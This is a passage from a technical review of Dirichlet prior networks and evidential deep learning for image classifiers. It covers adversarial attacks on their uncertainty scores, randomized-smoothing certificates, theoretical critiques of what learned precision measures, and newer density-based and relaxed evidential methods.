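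Kopetzki and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty could reveal the attacks. For the prior network on CIFAR-10, MI had an AUC-PR of 49.7% at radius 1.0 and 35.5% at radius 4.0. The lowest values in their tables suggest that they used equal numbers of attacked and clean images, in which case guessing would give 50% and the worst possible ranking 31%. They conclude that none of the models detects such attacks reliably. On MNIST, however, the prior network's MI still had an AUC-PR of 84.5% at radius 4.0, where the network's accuracy had fallen to 4.8%.

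### Attacks on the score itself

An attack on the uncertainty score is a more direct threat to outlier detection. It can make an ordinary image look like an outlier or an outlier look ordinary. Kopetzki and colleagues tested both attacks, using differential entropy as the score. The table shows AUROC in per cent at radius 1.0.

| Ordinary data and outliers | Model | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Outliers attacked |
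|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Prior network | 62.4 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Posterior Network | 87.0 | 20.2 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Evidential network | 88.0 | 15.5 | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Distilled ensemble | 87.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | Prior network | 99.8 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | Posterior Network | 91.6 | 80.2 | 62.6 |

Small changes to photographs almost completely reverse the prior network's ranking. On digits, the ranking barely changes at this radius, and the prior network is more robust than Posterior Network, though attacks on the ordinary digits reduce its score to 8.7% at radius 4.0.

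These results may not come from a reverse-KL network. The paper's appendix prints the prior network's loss in its forward-KL form and gives 10 as the usual target for the correct class. The results without attacks also fit forward KL. On SVHN, precision had an AUROC of only 45.6%, against 62.4% for differential entropy, and Nandy and colleagues saw a similar gap under forward KL but not under reverse KL. The network detected outliers poorly even before the attacks, since Malinin and Gales got about 98% on the same pair of datasets with either loss.

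### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Attacks can reveal a detector's failures, but they can't prove that it is safe. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee, though only for a smoothed version of the detector. This version adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the majority decision. The method then computes a radius around the input within which, with high statistical confidence, that decision will not change.

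Kopetzki and colleagues adapted this method to detectors that label each input "ordinary" or "outlier" using a threshold on differential entropy. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which the prior network's label was both correct and certified.

| Standard deviation of the noise | CIFAR-10 (ordinary) | SVHN (outliers) | MNIST (ordinary) | KMNIST (outliers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.2 | 3.7 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
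| 0.2 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 88.2 | 99.5 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 100.0 |

The perfect score on CIFAR-10 is worthless because the detector labels every input in-distribution once the noise is strong enough. On MNIST, strong noise makes it label nearly every input an outlier. A wrong label can also be certified, which Kopetzki and colleagues consider worse than an adversarial example. Only MNIST with mild noise gives useful guarantees for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, with an average radius of about 0.37.

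They also tried adding attacked or noisy images to the training data. Training on attacks against the class prediction raised the prior network's accuracy on MNIST at radius 4.0 from 4.8% to 79.5%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 46.4%. Outlier detection also got worse, and with the ordinary images attacked at radius 0.1, the AUC-PR on SVHN fell from 40.1% to 17.0%, close to the worst possible value of 15.4%. The training did not make attacks easier to detect for any of the models.

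In the revised conference version, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while median smoothing made the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing takes the median of the outputs over many noisy copies of an input.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In the 2018 study, the prior network that had not trained on attacks had a joint success rate of 0.8, so attacked images tended to look more ordinary to it than unaltered ones. Kopetzki and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 when the attack radius was large.

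Their disappointing results with adversarial training don't refute the 2019 defence either, because they describe adding attacked images to the training set, but not giving those images a separate low-precision target. Malinin and Gales got better results even though their limit allowed much larger changes than radius 1.0, so the size of the attacks can't explain the difference.

In their 2019 tests, Malinin and Gales altered only ordinary images and did not try an attack aimed directly at MI. Their results therefore don't show whether the detector would catch a house number altered to pass as a CIFAR-10 image. In 2026, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still credited reverse-KL training with better adversarial robustness, based on the 2019 paper. No later study seems to have tested that exact defence with stronger attacks.

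### Stronger tests of related methods

Other defences give reason for caution. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) broke two published defences for outlier detection with better adapted attacks. They also note that the Dirichlet models certified by Kopetzki and colleagues performed much worse than the best detectors even without attacks.

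Their own method combines an ordinary classifier with an in-or-out classifier whose output has a provable upper limit near each outlier. If w is the highest in-distribution probability that any allowed change to the outlier can produce, the final confidence with K classes cannot exceed 1/K + w(K − 1)/K. With ten classes and w = 0.1, the limit is 0.19. An ideal prior network's precision contains the same in-or-out information, but its training provides no such limit.

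Meinke and colleagues defend only against altered outliers, because an ordinary image with an unusual alteration arguably should count as an outlier. Malinin and Gales also wanted attacked ordinary images flagged, but Kopetzki and colleagues counted flagging them as a failure. Low scores in the Kopetzki table are therefore less alarming for attacked ordinary images than for attacked outliers, which should be flagged under either view.

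*HALO* (2025) argues that training must include attacks on both ordinary data and training outliers. Its two-dimensional example has two ordinary classes and two regions of outliers. Perfect robustness is possible in this example, but conventional adversarial training does not achieve it. The 2019 defence trained on attacked ordinary images but not on attacked outliers.

Even detectors built to resist altered inputs perform much worse under strong attacks. With a single CIFAR-10 class treated as ordinary, the average AUROC of the detector in *RODEO* (2025) fell from 87.4% to 70.2% under 1,000-step attacks and to 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) derives a radius around an input within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same and the uncertainty to stay low.

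Research on evidential networks is closer to the 2019 idea. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of these networks is sensitive to how strongly evidence for wrong classes is penalized, and can become ineffective. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) used AutoAttack to compare many adversarial training methods and found that several raised accuracy under attack but made uncertainty a worse guide to which predictions were wrong.

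While Malinin and Gales train the network to give an attacked image a much lower precision, Sournac and colleagues train it to give the attacked image nearly the same concentration parameters as the original. If the logarithm of each parameter moves by at most 0.1, for example, the precision changes by at most about 11%. In their experiments, this improved both accuracy under attack and the ranking of uncertain predictions. The method aims to keep correct predictions and reject wrong ones, not to flag every attacked image.

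## What the learned precision measures: theory and newer methods since 2022

The reverse-KL loss drives the precision towards β + K on ordinary data and towards K on training outliers. Since 2022 several theoretical papers have argued that a precision of, say, 110 doesn't measure how much the network has learned about an input, because the value comes from the loss and not from the amount of data. Precision can still rank inputs well, and an outlier detector needs only a good ranking.

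### What labels can teach

A network can learn accurate class probabilities from labels alone. If 70% of inputs of some kind have label 1, the average cross-entropy on them is lowest when the network predicts 0.7 for that label. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether a loss can also make a network learn an accurate distribution over class probabilities from labels alone.

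There is no true Dirichlet for the network to learn. Fitting a Dirichlet in the usual way requires a sample of probability vectors drawn from it, but each input has a single true vector, and the dataset contains only labels drawn from that vector. The spread of the Dirichlet describes the learner's state of knowledge, which the labels don't record.

Bengs and colleagues state two requirements using repeated tosses of one coin. First, the expected uncertainty about the coin must never rise as tosses accumulate, and must fall at some point. Second, with unlimited tosses, the distribution must shrink to a single point at the true probability.

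Some losses average an ordinary loss over draws from the predicted distribution. If the ordinary loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are, this average is never lower than the loss of the mean prediction. The best output is then a single point, whether there have been ten tosses or a million, which violates the first requirement.

Other losses add a penalty of λ times the KL divergence to the flat distribution for each training example. With cross-entropy and λ = 1/β, such a loss equals the ordinary part of the reverse-KL loss up to a constant factor. Bengs and colleagues claim that a large λ violates the second requirement and a small λ violates the first.

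Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which set the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point to 0 instead of minus infinity. After the correction, the claim about small λ no longer holds. The claim about large λ becomes stronger, because the distribution does not shrink to a point for any λ above zero.

In a simulation, Bengs and colleagues also computed the best distribution for a fair coin under squared error and measured its entropy in bits. A single point has an entropy of 0, and the flat distribution has 9.97.

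| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

They conclude that uncertainty does not decrease with more data, yet it falls steadily in two of these rows. The value 4.87 appears both for λ = 0.1 with 1,000 tosses and for λ = 10 with 100,000, so the result seems to depend only on the number of tosses divided by λ. This would happen if the simulation added the penalty once for the whole dataset, as Bayesian inference with a single prior does. The paper's formula adds one penalty per toss, which would keep the entropy for λ = 0.1 at about 9.7. The simulation therefore seems to test a milder loss than the theorems do, although the corrected theorem doesn't depend on the simulation.

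None of the losses in this paper has an outlier term, so the results apply to a reverse-KL network only on ordinary data.

### Two beliefs with the same mean

The 2022 results left open whether some better loss might exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to rule that out. Suppose a learner's real belief about the class probabilities is the distribution Q, but it reports Q̂. If L(Q̂, c) is the loss when the label turns out to be c, the learner expects a loss of

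S(Q̂, Q) = E[ Σ_c π_c L(Q̂, c) ], with π drawn from Q

A loss rewards honesty if S is lowest when Q̂ = Q. The theorem rules this out for any loss that meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss for a label falls if and only if the predicted mean probability of that label rises. The second is that the loss is sometimes lower for a prediction that gives the correct label a lower mean probability, as can happen with penalties on concentration, and that it also meets a requirement on how it treats the other classes. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every loss.

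A shorter argument gets to the main point without either condition. The loss L(Q̂, c) does not depend on π, so averaging over Q only replaces each π_c with its mean:

S(Q̂, Q) = Σ_c m_c L(Q̂, c)

Every possible report therefore has the same expected loss under two beliefs with the same mean, so no loss computed from labels can make each belief its own unique best report.

(The first case of the published theorem seems to claim slightly too much. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets its condition, and no dishonest report beats the honest one. But reports with the right mean and the wrong spread do equally well, so the loss still gives no reason to report the spread correctly.)

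Two learners use the reverse-KL loss with two classes and β = 100. One has seen no data and has a uniform belief about the class probabilities. The other has seen 10,000 labels, evenly split, and is almost sure that each class has probability one half. Both beliefs have a mean of one half, so both learners minimize their expected loss by reporting the Dirichlet parameters (51, 51), which overstates the first learner's knowledge and understates the second's.

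This argument applies to the ordinary part of the reverse-KL loss, because the label selects the target there. The outlier part uses no labels and compares the output directly with a flat Dirichlet that the researcher chose. Low precision on a training outlier is therefore a response the network was trained to give, not an estimate of anything.

Shen and colleagues raise a related objection, that the 2023 theorem has limited reach. If someone can construct a sensible target distribution for each input, a network can learn to match it by minimizing a KL divergence. Distillation from an ensemble supplies such targets, since the ensemble members' predictions are probability vectors.

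### The uncertainty budget

A critic who calls the learned uncertainty wrong needs something to compare it with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a reference distribution:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the same source.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on it and record the predicted probabilities at the input x.
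3. Repeat many times. The spread of the predictions is the reference distribution at x.

Jürgens and colleagues don't call this the true knowledge uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture and the training procedure. They argue that a faithful method should at least come close to it.

An estimate of a coin's probability of heads, p, from N tosses has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. A Dirichlet with mean p and precision α_0 has a variance of p(1 − p)/(α_0 + 1), so the two variances are equal when α_0 = N − 1. A reverse-KL network with two classes and β = 100 has an ideal precision of 102, which matches 103 tosses. The reference distribution would be about ten times narrower than the network's after 10,000 tosses, and about three times wider after 10.

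Their main theorem applies to losses that penalise the KL divergence to a fixed distribution, such as the flat one. For any source of data, there is a penalty weight λ and an input at which the predicted distribution differs from the reference distribution.

The proof rewrites the penalised loss as a constrained problem. The network must fit the labels as well as it can while its uncertainty, summed over the training points, stays at a level set by λ. Jürgens and colleagues call this level an "uncertainty budget". If λ is small enough, the budget is too small for the uncertainty in the reference distribution.

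The theorem shows only that some λ fails, which is weaker than the paper's overall message. The coin example fills this gap by showing that a λ that fits the reference at one sample size will be wrong at another.

Jürgens and colleagues used a single input feature in their classification experiment. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of label 1 varied from 0.5 to 0.9, and the test inputs ranged from 0 to 1. They trained small networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and built the reference from 100 fresh training sets.

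With the loss averaged over draws and no penalty, the network's 95% intervals shrank almost to nothing. With λ = 0.01 they were wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. The distance from the reference remained relatively large at all six values of λ, from 0 to 0.5. Setting λ = 0.01 corresponds to β = 100, so where the labels are evenly split, the ideal interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 at all three sample sizes.

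The paper's overview includes the 2019 reverse-KL loss and mentions its outlier penalty. But the penalty in the theorem is a sum over ordinary training points, so the proof doesn't cover the outlier penalty.

### A precision chosen by hand

The critique by Shen and colleagues is the most directly relevant of these to reverse-KL prior networks. Their unified loss includes the outlier term, and they prove that the ideal precision on ordinary data is β + K. The researcher chooses β before training, so the ideal precision does not depend on the number of training examples.

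Mutual information (MI) has the same problem. For a clear image with ten classes and β = 100, its ideal value is 0.035 regardless of the size of the training set. Shen and colleagues checked this by training on increasingly large samples, and found that accuracy on test images rose but the average MI hardly changed.

The estimate of data uncertainty is no more objective, because it depends on β. A clear image has no data uncertainty, since its label is never in doubt, but with ten classes the ideal network still assigns it an expected data uncertainty of 0.43 if β = 100 and 0.07 if β = 1,000. Shen and colleagues observed the same kind of dependence in trained networks.

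With training outliers, the ideal precision also depends on the relative densities of the in-distribution data and the outliers. It still doesn't depend on the sample size, because doubling both datasets leaves those relative densities unchanged.

Posterior Network's formula for the concentration parameters includes the number of training examples, but its loss has the same kind of fixed target. More examples therefore change the fit of the density model without necessarily raising the precision. The problem also extends to regression. Shen and colleagues show that their result covers the regression version of the reverse-KL loss, which Malinin and others introduced in 2020.

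### Prior networks as energy-based detectors

If precision does not measure knowledge, these methods must detect outliers for another reason. Shen and colleagues point to energy-based detection, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. This method trains the energy score, −ln α_0, directly. Its loss adds two squared penalties to cross-entropy, one for ordinary inputs whose energy is above a threshold m_in and one for training outliers whose energy is below a threshold m_out.

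Setting m_in = −ln β and m_out = −ln K gives nearly the same targets as the reverse-KL loss. With ten classes and β = 100, the thresholds are −4.6 and −2.3. The match is poor when β is not much larger than K. With 100 classes and β = 100, both thresholds are −4.6, although the exact reverse-KL targets still differ by a factor of two. The energy penalties are also zero once an input is past its threshold, whereas the KL divergence penalizes overshooting the target.

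If this reading is right, the KL divergence itself should matter little. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the concentration parameters and those of their targets, and detection on images changed little.

In theory, however, the two losses have different optimal outputs. The optimum under the replacement is α_c = (1 + β)^p(c | x). For an even split between two classes with β = 100, that gives a precision of 20, while reverse KL gives 102. The replacement would therefore bring back some of the old confusion between ambiguous inputs and outliers. Shen and colleagues also tested how well data uncertainty detects ambiguous images and found similar results for both losses, but data uncertainty is not the score that has to separate ambiguous inputs from outliers.

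They also compared a wide range of methods using CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. The table gives some of the AUROCs in per cent, with MI as the score. "Altered CIFAR-10" means test images that they blurred, scrambled or changed in contrast.

| Method | SVHN | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet | Altered CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL prior network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
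| Evidential deep learning | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Only the reverse-KL network was trained with outliers, from CIFAR-100, and it performed worst by a wide margin. The most striking comparison is with Belief Matching, whose loss is equivalent to the ordinary part of the reverse-KL loss. Taken at face value, these results mean that training with outliers made the network perform worse.

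But Malinin and Gales had reached 98.2% on SVHN with the same ordinary data, training outliers and score. Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicts in the literature to differences in architecture, above all batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch. When they removed it, the reverse-KL network detected outliers better.

They also report that its loss fluctuated strongly because the ordinary and outlier parts conflicted, so they chose the final version of the network by classification accuracy, which doesn't measure outlier detection. The standard deviation or margin they report for SVHN is also large, at 6.9 points. The result is good evidence that outlier training is fragile, especially since modern networks usually have batch normalization, but weak evidence about what the loss can achieve when training goes well.

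### Where a ranking is enough

Jürgens and colleagues give the main reply to their own critique, which is that outlier detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to get lower precision than familiar ones. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling every precision would also double the threshold computed from held-out data, and the detector would flag the same inputs.

The table above supports them. In bootstrap distillation, Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary networks on random 80% samples of the data, then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The distilled network's MI falls towards zero as the training set grows, as knowledge uncertainty on familiar inputs should, while the MI of Belief Matching stays almost constant. Yet the two methods' detection scores are within 2.2 points of each other on all four outlier sets, and Belief Matching is slightly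 ahead on two. So on CIFAR-10, measuring knowledge uncertainty more faithfully improved detection little, and it required training 100 networks. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage for distillation on CIFAR-100.

A ranking is not enough to decide whether more data would help. Suppose a clinic has trained a classifier on skin photographs and wants to know whether to pay doctors to label more. If MI stays at 0.035 from the first thousand training images to the millionth, the clinic can't use it to decide.

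The learned precision may not even show the clinic which images to label. If the training set has 20,000 photographs of a common condition and 20 of a rare one, and no training outliers look like either, an ideal reverse-KL network with ten classes and β = 100 gives images of both conditions a precision of 110. A real network may well give the rare condition a lower precision because it has learned that condition poorly, but the loss doesn't require this.

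Jürgens and colleagues correctly list active learning, the task of choosing which examples to label next, among the tasks that need only relative uncertainty values. But the reverse-KL loss trains the network to rank examples by how much they resemble the training outliers, rather than by how scarce the data is around them.

Precisions from different networks are also not comparable. A precision of 500 is high for a network trained with β = 100 but low for one trained with β = 1,000, so a rule such as "ask a specialist if the precision is below 50" can't be interpreted without knowing β and K.

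It is less clear what the ranking reflects in methods that train without outliers. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that these methods' scores may estimate how densely the training data fill the network's feature space, but they regard this as a hypothesis that needs more research.

### Adding density at test time

If detection works because of density, a method can measure density directly. Yoon and Kim (2024) do this for evidential networks in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*. They start with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one per class. A softmax classifier and an evidential network were both uncertain mainly along the boundary between the classes, and confident on outliers far from either crescent.

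They keep the training loss of Sensoy and colleagues, including its KL term, and train without outliers. They change how the network computes its output and limit how much the features can change when the input changes slightly, so that distances between features stay meaningful.

After training, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. For a test input, they compute the logarithm of the combined density and rescale it to a number s between 0 and 1. A value of 1 corresponds to the densest training example and 0 to the least dense one, and anything beyond that range is cut off. The concentration parameters are then

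α_c = exp(s × z_c)

where z_c is the logit for class c. Suppose there are three classes and the logits are (6, 0, 0). With s = 1 the precision is 405, and with s = 0.5 it is 22. With s = 0 every parameter is 1, which is the flat Dirichlet that a prior network has to learn from examples. Any input with a lower density than every training example gets this output, however confident the original logits were.

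Under this formula, a lower density raises the precision when all the logits are negative. For example, logits of (−1, −1, −1) give a precision of 1.1 at s = 1 but 3 at s = 0. The KL term makes this less likely, because it draws the parameters for the wrong classes towards 1 and thus their logits towards 0. The scale of s depends on a single training input, the one with the lowest density, so one corrupted training image could make many outliers look acceptable.

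Yoon and Kim prove that the predicted class probabilities become equal as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. They also prove that, under mild conditions, uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Prior networks have no such guarantees. Yoon and Kim also report state-of-the-art results on outlier detection and several related tasks.

The density approach still ranks inputs rather than measuring how much the network knows about them. The number s is relative to the rest of the training set, so adding more data of the same kind doesn't systematically raise it. The approach can only work if outliers have different features from ordinary inputs. Shen and colleagues plotted the features of a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional feature space and found that the network placed outliers in the same region as ordinary images.

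### Dropping the KL term

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* goes the other way and removes parts of the loss. Besides making the prior weight W adjustable, its authors drop two terms from the loss of Sensoy and colleagues. One is the variance of the predicted probabilities, which they blame for overconfidence because it keeps falling as evidence grows without limit. The other is the KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet, which in their view suppresses useful information in the amount of evidence. What remains is the squared error of the mean:

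Σ_c (y_c − m_c)², with m_c = (e_c + W/K)/α_0

This leaves the precision only partly free, unlike in an ordinary classifier. Evidence can't be negative, so no class probability can fall below W/(K × α_0). To bring even one class down to a probability of 0.001 with ten classes and W = 1, the network needs a precision of at least 100. Confident predictions therefore require high precision, even though the loss has no term for it.

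The constraint disappears when all classes are equally likely. A network with no evidence for any class then predicts the same mean, and has the same loss, as one with a thousand units of evidence for each. Jürgens and colleagues prove more generally that when a loss depends only on the mean of a Dirichlet, many different Dirichlets do equally well. The loss therefore can't teach a network to separate a completely ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. This may matter little on benchmarks with few ambiguous images, and the method's authors report state-of-the-art results in standard tests and in tests with few examples, video or noisy data.

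The table sets these methods beside the reverse-KL prior network.

| Method | KL term to a flat Dirichlet | Training outliers | Main influence on precision for ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL prior network | yes | yes | β |
| Belief Matching | yes | no | λ, which equals 1/β |
| Density-aware evidential learning | yes, for wrong classes | no | logits and feature density |
| Relaxed evidential learning (2024) | no | no | confidence of the prediction and W |
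| Bootstrap distillation | no | no | disagreement among 100 networks |

The KL term has stayed in use longer than training outliers have, and *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* still used a KL term in 2026. Early work on evidential networks relied more on outliers. According to the 2024 revision, one group used a generative model to produce outliers close to the training data, and another combined close outliers with distant ones.

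Evidential networks are now used in medicine, chemistry, physics and language processing, and the same paper lists active learning among their successful uses. Success in active learning doesn't contradict the critiques, because a score can pick out useful examples without measuring how much the network would learn from them. But deciding when to stop collecting data requires a measure that responds to the amount of data, such as the spread of a bootstrap ensemble.
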